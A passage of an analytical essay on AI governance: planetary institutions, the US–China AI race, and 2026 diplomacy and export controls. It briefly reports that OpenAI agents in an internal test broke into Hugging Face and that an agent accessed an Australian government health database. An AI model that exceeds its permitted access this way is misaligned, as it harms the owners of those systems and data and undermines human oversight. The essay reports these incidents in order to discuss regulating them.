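Chesterman's own examples show that governments could use more of their power over companies. Between 2020 and 2023, China reined in its technology companies, wiped trillions of dollars off their value and had Alibaba divided into six. In 1858 Britain dissolved the East India Company, which had once had its own army, and took over its territories. Companies' power over AI law therefore depends partly on what governments are willing to give up to curb it. The concentration that lets two governments block a planetary institution would also make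 such an institution easier to run if both agreed to it, because there would be few sites to inspect and few companies to audit. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This answers doubts about whether inspection is technically possible, but auditors would still need permission to enter.

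### What can start without their consent

Some useful work can be done without either government's permission. The UN panel published its preliminary report after the United States had voted against the panel. In September it published a brief on the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. This risk assessment is a narrow technical function, much like the ones David Mitrany wanted international cooperation to start with.

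Incident reporting could start with the victims. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, and he did not need Washington's consent to do so. If a few dozen countries put such reports into a shared register, they might notice a pattern that each would miss alone. But they would not hear about accidents that stayed inside a company, which are the warnings a regulator would most want. The panel has the same limit, because it can study only what companies disclose or outsiders discover.

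Countries could go a step further by setting conditions on access to their markets. The European Union's AI Act is binding and carries fines, and a larger group of importing countries could demand test results or incident reports from any company that wanted to sell to them. Supporters of the Act hoped it would spread European standards around the world. Chesterman thinks America's retreat from regulation has instead slowed serious governance and given the companies more leverage. Sales conditions would also do little to control a model that a company uses only internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

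Assessment and reporting can therefore begin now, while binding limits on frontier models have to wait for Washington and Beijing. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, which is also Blake and Gilman's theory of how institutions change. That theory had a small test in the summer of 2026, when the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Hugging Face break-in was part of the background to the meeting, but the United States still rejected global governance there. A worse accident might change that answer. Chesterman fears that institutions that could have helped prevent the first true AI emergency may then be created too late to stop the second. That is a good reason to build the register and strengthen the panel while they still threaten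 nobody's sovereignty, because a frightened government can give new powers to an existing body much faster than it can negotiate a new one.

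## The US–China AI race and Gilman's account of great-power rivalry, 2025–2026

Binding limits on frontier models would need the consent of both the United States and China, and many American officials and AI executives believe the two countries are racing for a lead in AI that will bring the winner lasting power. Since early 2025 Gilman has written a good deal about great-power rivalry, including between these two countries, but almost all of it concerns energy. His essays take no position on the AI race.

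### The Petrostate Axis and the Green Entente

In *Samuel Huntington Is Getting His Revenge*, Gilman (2025) contrasted the liberal order that followed the Cold War with a new politics of zero-sum deals and group identity. Huntington, a political scientist, predicted in the 1990s that future conflicts would follow the borders between civilisations. Foreign Policy, which published the essay on 21 February, summed up its thesis as the claim that Huntington's idea "wasn't wrong—it was just premature".

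A month later, Gilman made a more specific guess in his newsletter. In *A Planetary Geopolitical Realignment?* (2025), he imagined a "Petrostate Axis" of Washington and Moscow facing a "Green Entente" of Beijing and Brussels. The United States and Russia are among the world's biggest oil producers, and both gain from continued pumping. China and the European Union are the two biggest oil importers, which he argued is why they have become the fastest builders of renewable energy. China and the EU might begin with a joint clean-energy fund and supply agreements, then press for carbon tariffs against fossil-fuel economies, and eventually cooperate on military technology.

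Huntington put Europe and America together in the West, and Russia and China in separate civilisations, whereas Gilman's blocs split the West and pair each half with an outsider. Both pieces say the old order is finished, but they give different reasons for who would side with whom. Gilman called the second piece a speculation, plausible if not probable, and named obstacles to the realignment it describes. European human-rights advocates would object to a deep partnership with an authoritarian government, and less sentimental Europeans worry about China's long-term ambitions.

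Gilman mentions AI once in the March post, in passing, when he refers to "AI-driven energy defense systems" that Europe and China might build together. He also recounts a conversation with a former senior official in the French finance ministry, who told him that Europeans forced to choose a technology "stack" (the layers of equipment and software on which everything else runs) might prefer one controlled by Xi Jinping to one controlled by Elon Musk and Donald Trump. The official pointed out that Xi would not campaign with Germany's far right.

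Gilman later added Saudi Arabia to the petrostates and called the contest an "eco-ideological Cold War". In *At the Dawn of an Eco-Ideological Cold War*, he acknowledged that Silicon Valley wants vastly more electricity for AI, but thought the demand "may prove temporary" and doubted that it would turn the United States away from oil and gas. A longer essay, *The Coming Ecological Cold War*, appears under Eric Vandenbroeck's byline but is probably Gilman's. Its author says he came up with the "green entente" earlier, and the blog Daily Planet credits Gilman with the argument. According to the essay, members of America's security elite wanted more power stations so that American models could compete with Chinese ones, but had not yet changed Trump's energy policy. A country that joined the Green Entente would probably also have to build its computing on "the China stack".

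In this account, AI is a reason to want electricity and part of what a country gets when it picks a side. The account doesn't address whether one country can get far ahead or whether its lead would last, the two questions on which the race depends. Gilman's colleague Nathan Gardels (2026) argues more boldly in *Why China Will Rule AI* that open societies are at a disadvantage, a claim Gilman's own essays do not make.

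Some lists of Gilman's works include a 2026 book called *The Coming World Order*, but the Berggruen Institute's *Library*, which lists *Children of a Modest Star*, does not. The book's publisher and contents are unconfirmed, so it is not evidence of what Gilman thinks about AI.

### The case for the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the race in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that by about 2027 AI systems could do the work of AI researchers. Companies could then run vast numbers of them at once, make a decade of progress in a year or less, and build systems far more capable than people. He argued that a country with superintelligence might gain the kind of advantage over every other military that the coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War, when it was a few decades ahead in technology and destroyed a large army while losing very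 few soldiers.

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence was dangerous, which makes his argument stronger. A country one or two years ahead could slow down at the most dangerous stage to work on safety, but if it were only two months ahead, any delay would let its rival overtake it. On this view, people who worry about losing control of AI should want one side to be well ahead, and those who also prefer democracy to dictatorship should want that side to be the United States.

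Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that China is "several years behind the U.S." in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that there is no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost" during the critical period. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed American legislation under which developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He still opposes a general pause. Chip restrictions support this proposal by giving American developers more time to follow safety rules. A 90-day wait would make little difference if the nearest rival were a year behind, but developers might lose their lead if the rival were two months behind.

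Amodei's view of politics is also awkward for Gilman. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. Amodei writes that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years ago and now do most of the programming at the leading AI firms. If national governments are too slow to keep up with that change, a planetary institution would be slower still, since there is no plan for creating one.

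Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that superintelligence could be decisive but draw a different conclusion. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that no great power could let another acquire it. A state that saw a rival close to success would sabotage the project, first by spying and hacking and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Each side would know this and hold back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They therefore warn against an American crash programme to seize the lead, but they still want the United States to stay competitive in chips and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

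Their deterrent has an advantage over a planetary institution, because neither government needs to trust the other or give up any sovereignty. But it works only if each can tell how close the other is to the threshold. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not a better training method, and a government that misjudged the evidence might start a war over a model far from the threshold. Deterrence also does nothing about a dangerous open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Blake and Gilman's reply to their critics, that nobody can deter a virus, applies fairly well to that case.

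### A race without a finish line

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both countries, objects that the AI race has no finish line. In *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025), he and Paul Triolo argue for cooperation and warn that attempts to hold China back encourage it to become self-sufficient. Racing makes sense if the winner can then slow down for safety, but if the follower catches up within months, the leader has to keep racing.

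Defenders of the race answer that the finish line is the point where AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy the advances. The underlying disagreement is about how quickly advances spread. Graylin is right if a laboratory's discoveries leak, or if others can soon repeat them with less computing power, but if AI speeds up its own improvement and the necessary chips stay scarce, a lead of a few months could grow into one of years.

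Peter Hershock, a scholar of Asian philosophy at the East-West Center in Honolulu, questions whether the AI race is worth winning. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), he distinguishes problems, which people can solve because they agree on what would count as success, from predicaments, in which their own values conflict. He thinks intelligent technology presents a predicament. A country that won the race would still have to decide how much freedom to trade for convenience or security, and a lead over China would not help it decide. Like Gilman, Hershock starts from the interdependence of everyone affected, though he reached his view independently. They differ over the remedy. Gilman's institutions would each have a defined function, such as keeping carbon below a limit. If Hershock is right that the aims of AI are in dispute, those institutions could fail to agree on a function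 for it.

Neither criticism covers what an American president should do if China keeps going, which Singer (2026) addresses more directly in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*. Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's work on Chinese AI, describes an American debate stuck between people who want full treaties and people who think talks are useless unless China is desperate. Treaties are premature because the two governments cannot yet agree on what the most serious risks are. But a model that helped terrorists would endanger both countries whether a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou built it, and Singer thinks the two governments can cooperate on such dangers without trusting each other.

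### What happened in 2026

Evidence on computing power favours the view that America is ahead. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The comparison covers only two sites, but a gap that wide matters for training the largest models.

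The reason for the gap also matters for Gilman's theory. China has plenty of energy but lacks chips, since Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and its best ones use more electricity for the same work. Although energy may determine who buys whose gas, it has not so far determined who trains the strongest models. A country can therefore do everything Gilman's Green Entente is supposed to do, with abundant solar panels and batteries, and still be behind in AI.

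According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published by The Record in November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work. This is good evidence for Graylin's side of the argument, because a large US lead in computing has not stopped American businesses from choosing Chinese models. It does not refute Aschenbrenner, whose claim was about the military effect of much stronger systems than these companies need.

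After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

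In the same month, the US Commerce Department announced new export controls on AI and semiconductors. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, calls them the most serious effort so far to close loopholes, though she thinks significant ones remain. Washington was competing and negotiating at the same time, much as Singer recommends. The talks show that the race does not rule out cooperation, but they are too vague to show that either government would slow down a model for the other's sake.

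### How the forecast of blocs has fared

Gilman developed the forecast further in an essay that Agrawal, the editor of Foreign Policy, lists in a 2026 issue as *The New Metabolic World Order*. It seems to be the same piece as *Electrostates vs. Petrostates*, published online that March. As the blog Daily Planet summarises it, the likely result is a fragmented world of competing energy supply chains, in which middle powers avoid joining either bloc and bargain issue by issue. This forecast is more cautious than the one in the March 2025 post and fits events better.

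The part of Gilman's account about fossil fuels has held up well. Jacobs, in *The Iran war will accelerate the rise of the 'electrostate'*, describes how oil and gas producers led by Russia and Saudi Arabia blocked a proposal in the UN climate talks, and how its supporters then took it to a separate "coalition of the willing". Colombia hosted the coalition's first conference, which the Dutch co-organised. Trump has granted new drilling licences in the Arctic and withdrawn support for renewables. Countries that import fossil fuels have reasons to move away from them. Phenomenal World (2026) puts these countries' combined fuel bill at $1.7 trillion a year and reports that France announced $10 billion in subsidies for electric vehicles and heat pumps in April.

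Gilman's forecast about alliances has held up less well. In its trade deal with Trump in July 2025, the European Union said it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy by 2028, nearly the opposite of what a Green Entente would do. Europe had also put extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024 and did not build the partnership imagined in the March post. Among the petrostates, Lara Translate's *Electrostates vs. Petrostates*, a summary of the 2026 essay, notes that the United States and Russia remain at odds over Ukraine and that Moscow and Riyadh back opposing sides in several wars. Gilman did expect such strains, and reminded readers that China broke with the Soviet Union during the first Cold War, but his forecast becomes hard to test if it allows for every quarrel inside a bloc.

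China is also an odd leader for a green bloc. Rosenow (2026), in *What is an electrostate?*, notes that it still generated almost 60% of its electricity from fossil fuels in 2025, and prefers to treat electrification as a trend rather than as membership of a group. Gilman acknowledges that China keeps building coal plants but responds that its energy mix is shifting steadily towards renewables. That is a fair defence of the trend, but weaker support for the idea that shared energy interests will bind China to Europe.

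AI fits Gilman's blocs even less well. The frontier companies are American and Chinese, Russia has no comparable role, and Europe depends on technology from both countries. Only the Gulf fits his map at all, since its oil monarchies are close to Washington and want American chips. Even there, Dent treats the partners as a test of American security, which is not how governments usually treat settled allies.

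### Rival blocs and planetary cooperation

Gilman predicts a world of hostile blocs but recommends institutions whose decisions would bind all of them. His magazine, Noema (2025), called for a "Gaiapolitik" aimed at a livable biosphere but conceded in the same passage that politics was moving towards a more emphatic nationalism.

The blocs might even help with climate. China and Europe could together charge a carbon tariff on imports to pressure countries that refused to cut emissions, without waiting for Washington to agree. Gilman's March post includes this among the Entente's likely policies. He also writes, in *At the Dawn of an Eco-Ideological Cold War*, that Chinese industrial policy has done more to lower the cost of renewables than all the international climate conferences combined, which suggests that rivalry can be productive when countries compete to sell solar panels.

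The same reasoning works badly for AI. Cheaper solar panels reduce the danger that the planetary institution is meant to control, but more capable AI models may increase it. Any serious limit on AI also needs the consent of the US and China, the leading members of Gilman's opposing blocs. If he is right about how the world is dividing, his remedy for planetary problems is least available between these two countries.

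By 2025 Gilman expected multilateral institutions to play "at best, a supporting role", and thought they would matter only if they turned from abstract targets to practical work such as sharing technology and financing renewables. The year before, he and Blake had proposed a much stronger institution, the Planetary Atmospheric Steward, with enforceable rules. For AI, sharing technology is the hardest practical work to start with, because the United States uses export controls to prevent it.

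His comparison with the Cold War is a better starting point. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests the same year. Both agreements depended on the consent of two hostile states, and neither created an authority above them. The AI incident channel announced in September 2026 is a similar arrangement. It could be useful even if the two governments kept competing, provided that companies told their own governments about accidents and the governments were willing to share embarrassing news.
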